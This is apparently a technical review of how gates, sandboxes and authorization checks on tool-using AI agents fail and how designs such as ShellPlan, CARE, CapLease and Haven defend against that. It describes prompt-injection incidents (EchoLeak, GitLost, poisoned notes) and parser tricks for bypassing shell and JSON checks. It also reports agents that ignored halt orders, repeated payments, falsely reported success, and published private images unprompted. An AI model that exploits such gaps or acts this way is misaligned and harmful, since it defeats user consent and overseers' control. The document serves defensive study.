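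With the approval check added, these three models never published to the live version without authority. They switched to the test version in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. In all 12 runs where the approval held, they could still publish normally. None of them checked the approval's status before first trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma published in only two of 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of allowed steps or made errors, so their results show little about how they respond to a refusal.

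Direct orders to stop are no more dependable. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, sent agents a halt message while they were inspecting a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs, even in the 20 where they acknowledged the message. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. When the harness was set to end the run as soon as it detected the halt signal, the run stopped in all 120 trials across six models. The models that ignored the message are old, and the newer ones in Santos-Grueiro's study responded much better to notices.

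But even an agent that obeys every notice can't respond if a fact changes after its last turn. LangChain's approval process shows the model the current state when it requests a change, waits for a person to approve the change, then makes it without giving the model another turn. In 25 more runs with this process, Santos-Grueiro changed a relevant fact during the wait. Two runs never reached that point, and in the other 23 LangChain applied all 28 pending changes without authority.

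### Costs and assumptions

CommitGate's check took on average 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler check of the same evidence. Both checks used the same reservation method, so this difference doesn't include the time that reservations themselves add. The whole process, including issuing and using a reservation, took a median of about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

Competition for the same resource is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once, only one succeeded, and the other 15 had to start again because the ticket's version had changed. A longer reservation wouldn't have helped. When each worker had its own ticket, at least 95% finished within a 0.1-second reservation, and nearly all within a 0.3-second one.

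Santos-Grueiro also proved, with the proof checker Lean, that every effect in a mathematical model of the system has a valid justification at the moment of commit. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- Every protected effect passes through the sink.
- The sink's check and the effect happen as one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Issuers are honest, each justification has a unique identifier, and nobody can forge a signature.
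- For reservations, the services' clocks agree to within a known margin.

The proofs don't cover the Python code that implements the design, recovery from crashes, or changes to the policy itself.

The assumption about the policy may be the hardest to meet. In three of the five advisories where something changed, the relevant fact was a script's contents, the program a command name refers to, or the real location of a folder. Commit-time authorization would check these only if somebody had thought to list them.

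*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) presents a competing design, a commit-time check called BSC-R, and tests it on 4,403 cases in which an approval had become invalid. Checking only that the action matched the approved one let through 61% of these cases, while checking only the surrounding state and authority let through 39%. Checking both stopped every invalid case and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. However, these cases tested the facts that BSC-R was designed to check. It let through 25% of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers.

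On the same attacks, Shu reports a rate of 44.5% for a reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's method and zero for CONTINUITY, the system the attacks were written for. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction used a different policy and sink, and that some attacks involve facts the method doesn't cover, such as where data came from. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which design is better, but it does show that a check can make no errors on the facts it covers and still miss a quarter of the attacks.

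### Using one approval twice

An exact, up-to-date approval can still cause harm if it is used twice. Commit-time authorization doesn't use up the original approval. Repeating a change to a ticket usually fails because the first change has altered the ticket's version. But a payment might not alter any fact that its approval depends on, so it could go through again on the same approval.

A common defense is to issue a token that works only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't enough. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer, and the system issues a single-use token, z₁. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the transfer went through, so it asks for permission again. The system finds a valid confirmation from the user and issues a new token, z₂. Because z₂ is unused, the bank accepts it, as designed,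 and sends another $500, even though the user agreed to only one transfer.

Xu and colleagues call this **semantic replay**. Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the authorization itself:

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ identifies the action, including the user, the operation, its full details and the target; e is the event in which the user confirmed it; and b is the number of times it may happen. The definition doesn't include the tokens. If the agent asks again about the same action and the same confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record instead of creating a new one. To send $500 twice, the user confirms twice, and the second confirmation creates a second authorization.

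Each permitted use goes through three states, starting as *issued*. Just before contacting the bank, CapLease changes the state to *prepared* in one atomic step, so only one of several competing workers can proceed. It also computes an idempotency key from the record, the use number and the tool. When the bank returns a receipt with the same key, the state becomes *committed*. If CapLease crashes after contacting the bank, the use is still marked as prepared, and CapLease retries with the same key. Reusing the key avoids the duplicates that arose in Li's simulations when agents changed it between attempts.

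Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 10,152 simulated actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. These rates cover only cases where something has gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents repeat actions in normal use.

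Xu and colleagues then compared CapLease with other defenses on 282 high-risk actions. Three systems that check whether an action is permissible reduced unauthorized first attempts to between 1% and 11%, but allowed every repeat that used a fresh token. A system with single-use grants stopped all reuse of the same grant, but allowed every repeat that used a new grant. CapLease, combined with a check on the first attempt, stopped all the repeats. The other systems allowed repeats with new tokens because they keep no record that links one token to the next. This doesn't mean that they perform badly at what they were designed to do.

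An ordinary server database with the same records and rules did as well as CapLease. The durable record provides the protection regardless of the token's format, so a company could add the record to a system it already has. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the three steps took an average of 0.92 milliseconds.

The system also has to recognize when two requests mean the same thing, or an agent could get a second authorization by wording the request differently. In a test of 324 equivalent pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share the system failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. With these rules, the system didn't wrongly match any of 324 other pairs that had different effects.

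The database can't prevent duplicates alone. Xu and colleagues confirmed that a service that ignores idempotency keys may still carry out an action twice after a crash. The guarantee also depends on the database never losing its record of used approvals. If the company restores last night's copy after a failure, approvals the agent used this morning will look unused, and the same payments could go out again.

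## When the checker and the executor read a command differently

Even if an approval matches a request exactly, the wrong action can still happen, because the program that checks the request and the program that carries it out may interpret the same text differently. Programmers call this a **parser differential**. A parser is the part of a program that turns text into structured data.

Suppose an agent requests the payment of invoice 118 in JSON, a common text format that gives each value a name, and the request names the amount twice:

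`{"invoice": 118, "amount": 4800, "amount": 48000}`

If a payment command contains two amounts, $4,800 and then $48,000, a checker that keeps the first will approve $4,800, and bank software that keeps the last will pay $48,000. Comparing digests of the text wouldn't catch this, because nobody has changed the text.

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the official standard, recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them. It describes the behavior of software that receives repeated names as "unpredictable". Many programs keep only the last value, some return all of them, and others report an error. According to *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects* (Hatlen, 2017), the MySQL database kept the first value at the time. Go's older JSON parser keeps the last, as *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (Trail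 of Bits, 2025) shows. That parser also ignores capitalization in names, so a checker that rejects only exact duplicates could still approve a request with both "amount" and "Amount".

Large numbers cause a similar problem. Programs reliably read whole numbers the same way only up to 2⁵³ − 1, which has 16 digits. If the request gives a longer account number as a number rather than text, one program may round it and another may not.

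A security reviewer for the IETF warned in 2017 that keeping only the first or last duplicate could let a request bypass security checks when different programs work together. Kivalo and Ginzboorg later found exploitable disagreements in 59.7% of the parser pairs they tested (*Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, 2026). They searched for malformed and ambiguous text that would cause such disagreements, so the figure doesn't show how often parsers disagree on ordinary messages.

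The remedy is fairly simple for JSON. The checker rejects ambiguous requests, writes a new message from the values it has approved, and sends that to the bank instead of the original. The Go Blog describes a trend toward parsers that reject ambiguous input, so that two programs are less likely to accept the same text but read it differently.

### Two readings of a shell command

This problem is harder for coding agents because they do much of their work through a shell, a program that reads a line of text and starts other programs. A single line can chain several commands, insert one command's output into another, and write to a file, and the shell may fill in variables and filenames just before running it.

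In many products, a checker parses each shell command, compares it with the user's rules, and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. If the checker allows the command, the product passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again.

OpenAI's *Rules* describes how the gate in its coding agent, Codex, checks shell commands. If a command consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators, Codex splits it into its parts, checks each one and applies the strictest result, so a destructive command can't get approved by following a harmless one. If the text uses more complicated features, Codex doesn't split it and applies the rules to the whole shell invocation. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if Codex and the shell end each command at the same place.

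### What ParseGap measured

*ParseGap* (Jieyu Li, 2026) tested the gates of eight coding agents in November 2026: Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. All eight passed approved text to a shell.

For each test, Li gave a command to the product's unmodified checker and separately ran it in the Bash shell inside an isolated container. Monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. A violation was a command that the checker allowed even though its effects broke the policy. The main policy let an agent inspect files but not change them. Li counted an attack only if it had a forbidden effect in Bash, so no product got credit for blocking text that would have done nothing.

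Li traced the violations to 17 causes:

| Kind of cause | Number |
|---|---|
| Parsing errors | 7 |
| Gaps in checks on arguments, environment settings or redirected output | 5 |
| Faults in confinement or in the classification of dangerous commands | 2 |
| Permissive default settings | 2 |
| One permission rule wrongly overriding another | 1 |

One parsing error came from a flaw in an open-source parser that both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use. The parser left a second command out of its output, so the products' rules couldn't block it, but Bash still ran it. Li reported the new flaws to the affected companies and withheld the exact text that triggers this one until they could fix it.

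Even a checker that parses a command exactly as the shell does can misjudge what the program will do with its arguments. Some programs for inspecting files can also write a file or start another program when given certain options, so a rule that allows the program by name allows those uses too. Li tested 55 such cases. Among the products, Continue allowed the fewest, at nine, and Qwen Code allowed 47. Mistral Vibe had 15 handwritten guards for particular programs and still allowed 20.

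The last kind of disagreement is about confinement. Codex can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system prevents them from changing files. In Li's tests, the read-only sandbox on its own prevented lasting changes in all 55 cases. But when a command matches an "allow" rule, Codex runs it outside the sandbox, even if the user has selected read-only mode. With rules that allowed common inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands would have lost this protection.

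Li classifies this as a defect, but OpenAI documents it as the purpose of the rules, which control what Codex may run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that letting common harmless commands run there without approval speeds up ordinary work. Codex therefore behaves as documented, but a user could easily read "allow" as permission to run the command within read-only mode. The arrangement is also fragile, because a command that the gate allows by mistake runs without the sandbox that could have contained it.

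Other products have similar exceptions. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a list of commands that always run outside the sandbox, although they still go through the usual permission process. A setting stops the agent from asking to run other commands outside the sandbox, but it doesn't affect those on the list. It would be safer to decide separately whether a command may run and whether it may leave the sandbox.

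Li also tested whether these weaknesses had real effects when a model operated the product. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced forbidden effects in all eight products, although one of these, Continue, permitted the commands by default. In the seven products with active restrictions, GPT produced forbidden effects in 32 of 33 trials and DeepSeek in 24 of 33. In six of DeepSeek's nine failures, the model didn't issue a shell command, so the gate had nothing to block.

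The prompts in these trials asked for the test commands directly, so the results show that the gates can fail in real use, but not how often. In a smaller test, Li put the instructions in a project's introductory file, where an attacker might put them. GPT produced the effect in all nine trials across OpenCode and Roo Code, and DeepSeek did in three of nine.

Published security advisories suggest that such failures are common. Li counted 171 advisories about ways to bypass shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw accounted for 113, and ten other coding agents for the remaining 58.

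### ShellPlan's single reading

Li's remedy, ShellPlan, parses a command once and never gives the text to a shell. Suppose an agent wants to count the lines in a file that contain the word "refund". It proposes `grep refund notes.txt | wc -l`, where the vertical bar sends the first program's output to the second. ShellPlan turns this into a typed plan, a structured record with a separate place for each part of the command:

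| Step | Program | Arguments | Output goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grep | "refund", "notes.txt" | Step 2 |
| 2 | wc | "-l" | The agent |

More formally, each command in a plan has the form

c = ⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩

where A holds any temporary settings, w₀ is the program, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R lists the files that its input or output is redirected to. A larger plan joins such commands in sequence, makes one depend on another's success, connects them as above, or nests one inside another. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash's language, and it refuses to run anything else without a person's approval.

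ShellPlan then checks every command in the plan. The program must be on the allowed list, and its arguments must fit a specification of the permitted options and number of filenames. ShellPlan therefore refuses an option that nobody anticipated, whereas Mistral Vibe's guards check only for known dangers.

Git needs an extra check because a project's settings can make an apparently harmless Git command start other programs. ShellPlan reads those settings first and does not run Git if any of them are missing from a list of safe settings.

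If everything passes, ShellPlan starts each program directly through `execve`, a request to the operating system that takes a program and a list of separate arguments. The program receives a semicolon inside an argument as ordinary text, whereas a shell might treat it as the end of a command. ShellPlan expands variables and filename patterns itself, then checks the arguments again because a pattern could expand to a filename that the program would treat as an option. ShellPlan never changes the operating system's sandbox.

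### The proof and its assumptions

Li's first theorem is that every program ShellPlan starts directly is either part of the approved plan or one of a few fixed, read-only checks, and that no part of the command text reaches a shell. The proof starts with single commands, where only one piece of code can start the program, and that code runs after the checks. Larger plans are made of smaller ones, so the theorem holds for a larger plan if it holds for each of its parts.

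This establishes which programs ShellPlan starts, but not what they do afterward. The second theorem covers their effects. It states that an approved plan can start no other programs and write no other files than the policy permits, apart from a few known exceptions such as temporary files and updates to Git's index. It depends on two assumptions:

- The computer's settings and programs outside the project folder are trustworthy. An attacker may control only the files in the project and the text that the agent reads.
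- Each program behaves as its specification describes.

Li tested the second assumption in two ways. The specifications correctly identified whether each of 1,213 program options uses the next word as its value, where an earlier version had made nine mistakes. Li also tried 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git commands each, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These checks make the assumption more plausible for the versions tested, but an update to one of the programs could make it false.

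The second theorem doesn't cover programs without a specification. A test runner, for example, executes the project's own code, which can do almost anything. Li also leaves confidentiality out of the threat model, so ShellPlan might let an agent use an allowed program to read a private file outside the project.

### How ShellPlan performed

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack cases. Li designed both the tests and ShellPlan, and several of the test sets target the same weaknesses that ShellPlan was built to remove, so this result isn't an estimate of how it would do against new attacks. The first audit of its code, however, found eight security flaws, and the second found six more. In the third, none of 21 active attacks succeeded under the read-only policy, but Li found that ShellPlan could still write to some disguised Git files when it had permission to change the project.

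Li then compared ShellPlan with other defenses using ten models, nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks. Nobody was available to approve refused commands, so the agents had to find another way or give up:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 of 90 | 84 of 100 | 2.11 ms |
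| Language model as judge | 6 of 90 | 87 of 100 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 of 90 | 74 of 100 | 1.28 ms |

How much ShellPlan hindered harmless work depended mainly on the model. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard programming tasks both with and without ShellPlan. The four smaller models completed 33 of their 40 harmless tasks without it and only 18 with it. Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately included requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. This made the overall figure worse but also tested whether agents could recover from a refusal. Agents often recovered by rewriting the command or using another tool.

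In a separate test, ShellPlan distinguished read-only commands from others more accurately than Mistral Vibe and Codex did. It refused 7.5% of 161 ordinary read-only commands, compared with 17.4% for Mistral Vibe and 23% for Codex. It also allowed none of 316 commands that weren't read-only, while the other two each allowed two.

In Li's last test, Codex sent all its shell commands through ShellPlan, which blocked five attacks that had succeeded in ordinary Codex. ShellPlan ran its commands under an account with few privileges but outside Codex's sandbox, so there was one fewer barrier to contain a mistake. The test also showed that at startup, Codex itself could run a program named in an untrusted project's settings before the model had proposed anything, so no gate on the agent's commands could have caught it.

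### CARE's standard form

Another remedy is to rewrite a command in a standard form before judging it. The same command can have many spellings because a shell ignores some quotation marks, decodes special characters and lets one command wrap another. A checker that looks for only one spelling of a dangerous command may miss the others.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, remove wrappers, simplify quotation marks and decode some disguised text. CARE does this with fixed rules and without running anything. It then gives the result four scores between 0 and 1 for how dangerous the command appears:

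score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

"Meaning" reflects what the program usually does, "paths" reflects which files it touches, "patterns" reflects whether it matches known attacks, and "structure" reflects how the parts fit together. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one of the signs of danger is especially strong, and otherwise asks a language model.

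Suppose a developer's agent copies a finished program to a company server. CARE scores the command 0.40 for meaning because it uses the network, 0.75 for patterns because it transfers files between machines, and zero for the rest. Both nonzero scores are weighted by 0.3, so the total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the limit for blocking. In one such case, the language model recognized the transfer as routine and allowed it.

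On 549 commands, CARE detected 75.9% of the 220 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.9% of the 329 safe ones, taking 2.32 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its blocks would then be false alarms.

CARE did less well on material from other sources. In three tests, it wrongly blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands. On published exploits, a simple filter with 22 rules had a better overall balance of detection and false alarms. But CARE detected 91% of 250 disguised commands, which suggests that the standard form helps with the problem it was meant to solve.

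The language model sometimes made CARE less effective. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a sandbox, where 74.8% succeeded without a guard. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5% because the model allowed commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may have made it more likely to classify them as normal.

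The scoring formula also lets CARE allow an unknown program if nothing else looks suspicious. The program gets 0.35 for meaning, but its total is only 0.105, which is low enough to pass. ShellPlan would refuse the same program. This difference probably explains much of why CARE interferes so little with ordinary work. It blocked only one command in a set of 300 harmless tasks, but it can't give the kind of guarantee that ShellPlan is meant to provide.

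With CARE, the shell also interprets the command separately. CARE judges the standard form, but the shell runs the original command, so a disguise that CARE fails to remove can still work. Running the standard form instead would close this gap, but some legitimate commands might then fail or do something different, because Liu and colleagues designed the form for judging commands and it doesn't recover a command's full meaning.

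### Running what was checked

As a general rule, the executor should run the object that the checker approved, not go back to the text it came from. ShellPlan does this with its plan, and the JSON checker does so by sending a message built from the approved values. The gateway described by Kodathala and colleagues applies the same rule to what a person approves.

Following the rule changes the consequences of a parsing mistake. A conventional gate that misreads a command may let a forbidden action through, whereas ShellPlan runs the misread version, which has still passed all the checks. In one case Li found, Bash printed "test=hello world" but ShellPlan printed only "test=" because it hadn't passed some input along. This error was harmless, but a wrong result could mislead an agent later in its task, so accuracy still matters. On one set of recorded programming sessions, ShellPlan's output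 matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons.

Two programs can use the same structure for an action and still interpret its fields differently. If the checker approves an amount of 4800 as dollars and the bank's software reads it as cents, the supplier gets $48. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a similar fault in a gate that judges structured actions. Two programs produced the same type of action but used one field in different roles, so the gate gave opposite decisions on the same request depending on which program had sent it. The remedy is to define each field precisely, including its unit, and to test every program that writes or reads it against the same examples.

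Jing also found a parsing failure that let actions through. When the program that converts commands into structured actions couldn't parse a broken command, it hid the error and returned an empty list, so the gate had nothing to forbid. Jing fixed this by making the converter report an error, which makes the gate refuse the command. With the finished gate, the number of test scripts with forbidden effects fell from 25 out of 65 to zero, and the gate blocked none of the eight harmless ones. But the approved scripts still ran through a shell, which read them again, so the test doesn't show what removing that second reading would add.

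The rule's main drawback is that it limits flexibility, because someone has to teach the checker every feature and program that agents may use. Li replayed recorded sessions from two sources to measure the effect. In 48 sessions from one source, ShellPlan admitted 75% of the read-only steps. In 12 sessions from the other, it admitted none of the 108, because the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Changing folders and using a line-numbering program accounted for 90% of all refusals, so adding support for both would remove most of them. Each addition also creates more code to test, and the flaws found in the early audits show how easily such code can go wrong.

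For commands outside the supported set, a designer can have a person review them, but that person must interpret the shell text and may make the same mistakes as a gate. Another option is to run the command in a copy of the project, as Cordon does, and judge the changes instead of the text. This works only if the sandbox around the copy stays on no matter what other rules allow.

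## Outputs that take effect without being checked

A gate can check only the outputs sent to it, even if it interprets every command correctly. An agent also writes replies, chooses web addresses, edits files and leaves notes for later, and many products send none of these through the gate. Any that can still have an effect are unguarded. Complete mediation applies to effects of every kind, so a company that checks each payment request still falls short of it if the same agent can reveal the supplier's bank details in a web request.

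### Reads that also send data

An agent can leak data by reading a web page, which developers often let it do without approval because reading seems to change nothing. To fetch a page, the agent has to send its address to a server, and it can put almost anything in that address. If hidden text in invoice 118 causes the agent to include the company's bank balance, the server's owner can read the balance in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

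A tool can also send data without the agent's involvement. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also reports each use to an outside metrics service. The tool's description mentions only the file, so a gate that relies on descriptions would treat the tool as local.

The remedy is to treat every outgoing request as a possible message. A harness can restrict the agent to addresses that existed in full before the agent read anything private. Such an address can't contain the private data, though the agent's choice among several addresses could still reveal a little of it. A list of permitted domains is easier to maintain but weaker. Adam and colleagues point out that reading a social media post and publishing one may involve the same domain.

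### Text that another program displays

An agent's reply to its user isn't a tool call, so a gate on tool calls doesn't check it. The program that displays the reply may still act on it, for example by loading an image from an address in the text.

This happened in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. The security research group Aim Labs published the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. An attacker only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, instructions in it could make Copilot put confidential material into the address of an image. The employee's program then requested the image automatically, without a click, which sent the material to the attacker. Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers.

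Microsoft already had a classifier for prompt injection, a filter for outside links, and a list of sites the page could load images from. The list didn't help because some of the Microsoft services on it would forward requests to other addresses. A destination is therefore safe to approve only if it can't forward data elsewhere.

GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, later had a similar flaw. GitHub fixed it by no longer displaying images in the chat, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). This blocks harmless images too, but it doesn't depend on recognizing malicious text. A less restrictive version would display only images that the harness supplies.

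### Files that another program runs later

A coding agent may have permission to edit any file in its project. Some of those files contain commands that a text editor, a test system or the shell will run later, often with more authority than the agent has. The gate processes the change as an ordinary edit, and the harm comes when the other program runs the commands.

Code in a pull request can run before anyone merges it, because many projects automatically test each pull request and the tests run the proposed code. GitHub uses the term "pwn request" for a severe form of this problem, in which a workflow with write permission and access to secrets runs code from an outsider's pull request. The compiler for GitHub Agentic Workflows warns when a workflow uses a trigger that creates this risk and doesn't turn off the step that fetches the code. In strict mode, it refuses to compile the workflow.

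The process that runs an agent's files should therefore have no access to secrets and no write permission until someone has reviewed the files. If the agent edits a file that runs automatically, the checker should treat the edit as a request to run the file's contents.

### Notes that other agents follow

Agents may keep notes between runs or leave messages for other agents. These have no immediate effect, but another agent may later act on them with its own permissions. For example, an agent that reads bug reports from strangers could store a false statement about which software package is safe, and an agent that prepares releases could rely on it the next day.

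GitHub calls this cache poisoning. Its specification assigns each workflow run one of four trust levels and gives each level a separate store that can be written to only by runs at that level. A run that has read a stranger's comment therefore can't add to the notes of a more trusted run. Each store's label also includes a short digest of the policy settings, so the system can detect changes to them.

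*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes how coding agents exposed more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. Developers had asked for screenshots to show reviewers that a visual change worked. The agents used GitHub through a command line, which couldn't attach images to a private pull request, so they put the images in public repositories.

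Within a week, over a dozen agents at one software vendor had turned this workaround into a skill, a set of instructions that an agent follows for a type of task. They then published over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

It is less clear how many of the 13,000 images the agents published on their own initiative. In about a third of the organizations, developers were using a small tool made for publishing screenshots, and some may have chosen it themselves. But Glow reproduced the behavior in a test with Claude Code, which created a public repository after reasoning that reviewers couldn't see images from a private one. A company can limit the spread of this behavior by requiring a person to review shared skills, as they would shared code, before other agents can load them.

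### Words that persuade a person

The agent in the accounts department can't change the supplier's records, but it can write in its daily summary that the supplier has moved to a new bank and that someone should update the account number. If an employee does so, the change comes from an authorized person with a valid password. The checker will then compare a fraudulent payment with the altered record and find that they match.

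No filter can reliably remove this risk, because an agent that couldn't influence anyone would be useless. The company can instead control what happens after an employee accepts the advice. For a new account number, the employee should call the supplier on a phone number already on file, and a second person should confirm the change.

People also act on an agent's claims about what it has done. In Li's simulations, agents usually reported success even when they had carried out an action twice. The screen should therefore take a payment's status from the bank's records and show it separately from the agent's report.

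### A public comment with private text

Some outputs pass through a controlled channel and still leak data, because the check ignores where the content came from. Sasi Levi of Noma Security demonstrated this in July 2026 on GitHub Agentic Workflows, where a separate job publishes what the agent proposes. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue and could post a comment in reply, but it could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

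Levi opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from both that repository and a private one, and posted the contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried different wordings until the model complied. The two repositories appear to have been test projects, so this was a demonstration.

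The workflow had permission to post comments, so keeping the write token away from the agent didn't help. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning its MCP server's requests to public repositories and blocking those that contained an exposed secret (GitHub, 2025). Such a scan can catch a password, but it might not have helped here, because a private project's README may contain only ordinary prose.

The check needed to compare the people who could read the comment with the people who could read its sources. If o is an output and s is the place where it would appear, a simple version of the rule is:

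publish(o, s) ⇒ readers(s) ⊆ readers(d) for every d in sources(o)

Everyone who can read the place where an output is written must already have permission to read every piece of data the output derives from. This rule forbids a public comment that draws on a private README, because anyone can read the comment but only some members of the organization can read the README. It would allow the same text in the private repository. To apply the rule, the checker needs a record of which data the output came from.

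GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the general approach, information-flow control, which tracks how secret and how trustworthy data is. GitHub's tool gateway attaches a secrecy label to private data and gives each output channel a list of labels it accepts. GitHub describes a way to generate this list from the repositories the agent may read. But such a list doesn't account for who will see the output, and if the agent may read all repositories, the channel accepts every write.

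A stricter default came soon afterward. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change to the workflow compiler dated six days after Levi's post, refers to default protections against private data flowing to public places. The change adds a way to turn them off for particular servers or, outside strict mode, entirely. It doesn't mention Levi's findings, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that the flaw had no fix in code, and that GitHub hadn't added the documentation warning Noma had proposed. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, but code can prevent this leak even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The gateway only has to check where the data came from and who can see the destination.

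Whoever configures the workflow is partly responsible. According to GitHub, an agent can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and the organization must supply an extra credential for it to read other private repositories. With that credential, the agent may read everything the credential covers unless the workflow's author sets a narrower limit. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* summarizes Noma's advice, which includes giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly.

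GitHub also filters what the agent reads. In public repositories, by default it admits only content that meets an "approved" trust level. It isn't clear whether this filter was active in Levi's test. The filter would make an attack by a stranger harder, but a trusted contributor might still paste in text that contains an injection.

The danger was known before Levi's report. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a 2025 attack in which an issue in a public repository led an agent to reveal private information. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had tried prompt injection in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors, including one attempt hidden in a comment invisible to people reading the page. An organization can avoid the trifecta by using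 one agent for public issues and another, with no public output, for private code.

### How Haven checks a tool's code

To guard an exit, a developer must know which tools lead to it. Adam and colleagues at Brown University built an unnamed prototype, here called Haven, that finds this out from a tool's code instead of its description.

The tool's developer first runs an analyzer that considers every possible path through the code and finds the operations that affect files or the network. It doesn't use a language model, so the same code always gives the same result. The output is a short summary called a synopsis. For the file-writing tool that also reports to a metrics service, the synopsis shows three connections:

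- The file path can influence a write to the disk.
- The content can influence a write to the disk.
- The content can influence a transmission over the network.

The metrics service receives only the tool's name and the length of the content, but the analyzer still reports the third connection. The analyzer is designed to be cautious, which is sensible for secrets but can cause unnecessary refusals.

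When the tool's server connects, it sends the synopsis to the program on the user's side. Before each call, that program compares the synopsis with a policy for the current situation. In one example, the policy denies everything by default, allows file changes inside the project folder if the user asked for an edit, and forbids network transmissions if the data is sensitive.

The analyzer can't determine which file the tool will change, because the path arrives only when the agent calls the tool. So Haven also requires a small sandbox around each operation, with settings that the user's program sends with the call. Just before the tool writes a file, the sandbox checks the path against those settings and blocks any write outside the project. A single sandbox around the whole server would be less flexible, because it would apply the same rules to every user and task.

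The tool's developer must add these sandboxes and could forget one or connect it incorrectly. Haven runs a second analysis to check that every operation uses a sandbox and that no code can change the settings. It rejects a tool with an unprotected operation unless the policy explicitly allows that effect.

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on one tool server in three situations, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one situation, an agent copied a settings file into a project and published the project on GitHub. The file contained a secret key only in the harmful version. Haven could either block the network or hide only that file and let the agent publish the rest of the project.

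| Defense | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Haven | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases can show that the combination works, but not how often it would work. The researchers chose the cases and replayed recorded sessions, so the agents could not try another approach after a refusal. The test also assumed a correct policy for each situation. In practice, someone or something would have to recognize that the settings file contained a key.

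The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyze. The analysis also stops where a tool calls a shell command or a web service. A full system would need special hardware to prove that the server is running the code the developer analyzed.

Haven covers the effects of tools, so it wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, in which the user's own program fetched the image. It could in principle have blocked Levi's public comment if the policy had treated the private README as sensitive.

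### Listing effects from the exits backward

A developer who lists an agent's effects by reading its tool descriptions will miss any that the descriptions leave out. It is safer to start with the places where data can leave or a change can last, and then trace backward to everything that can reach them. For the accounts agent, the list might begin like this:

| Exit | What can reach it | Guard |
|---|---|---|
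| Bank | The payment tool | Signing service outside the agent's reach |
| Internet | The browser, shell commands, code inside tools | Firewall that blocks unlisted destinations |
| Employee's screen | Replies and summaries | Plain text, with no remote images |
| Shared folder | The file tool, shell commands | Review before another program runs a file |
| Stored notes | Any run of the agent | Separate notes for runs that read outside email |
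| Supplier records | Employees who follow the agent's advice | Telephone call and a second person |

Anything missing from the list should be blocked. In one automated test of GitHub's July change, a firewall blocked connections to six Google domains, including ones for signing in and for checking for dangerous websites. The test had started a browser, which probably made these connections by itself. They may well have been harmless, but a list of the agent's tools wouldn't have shown them.

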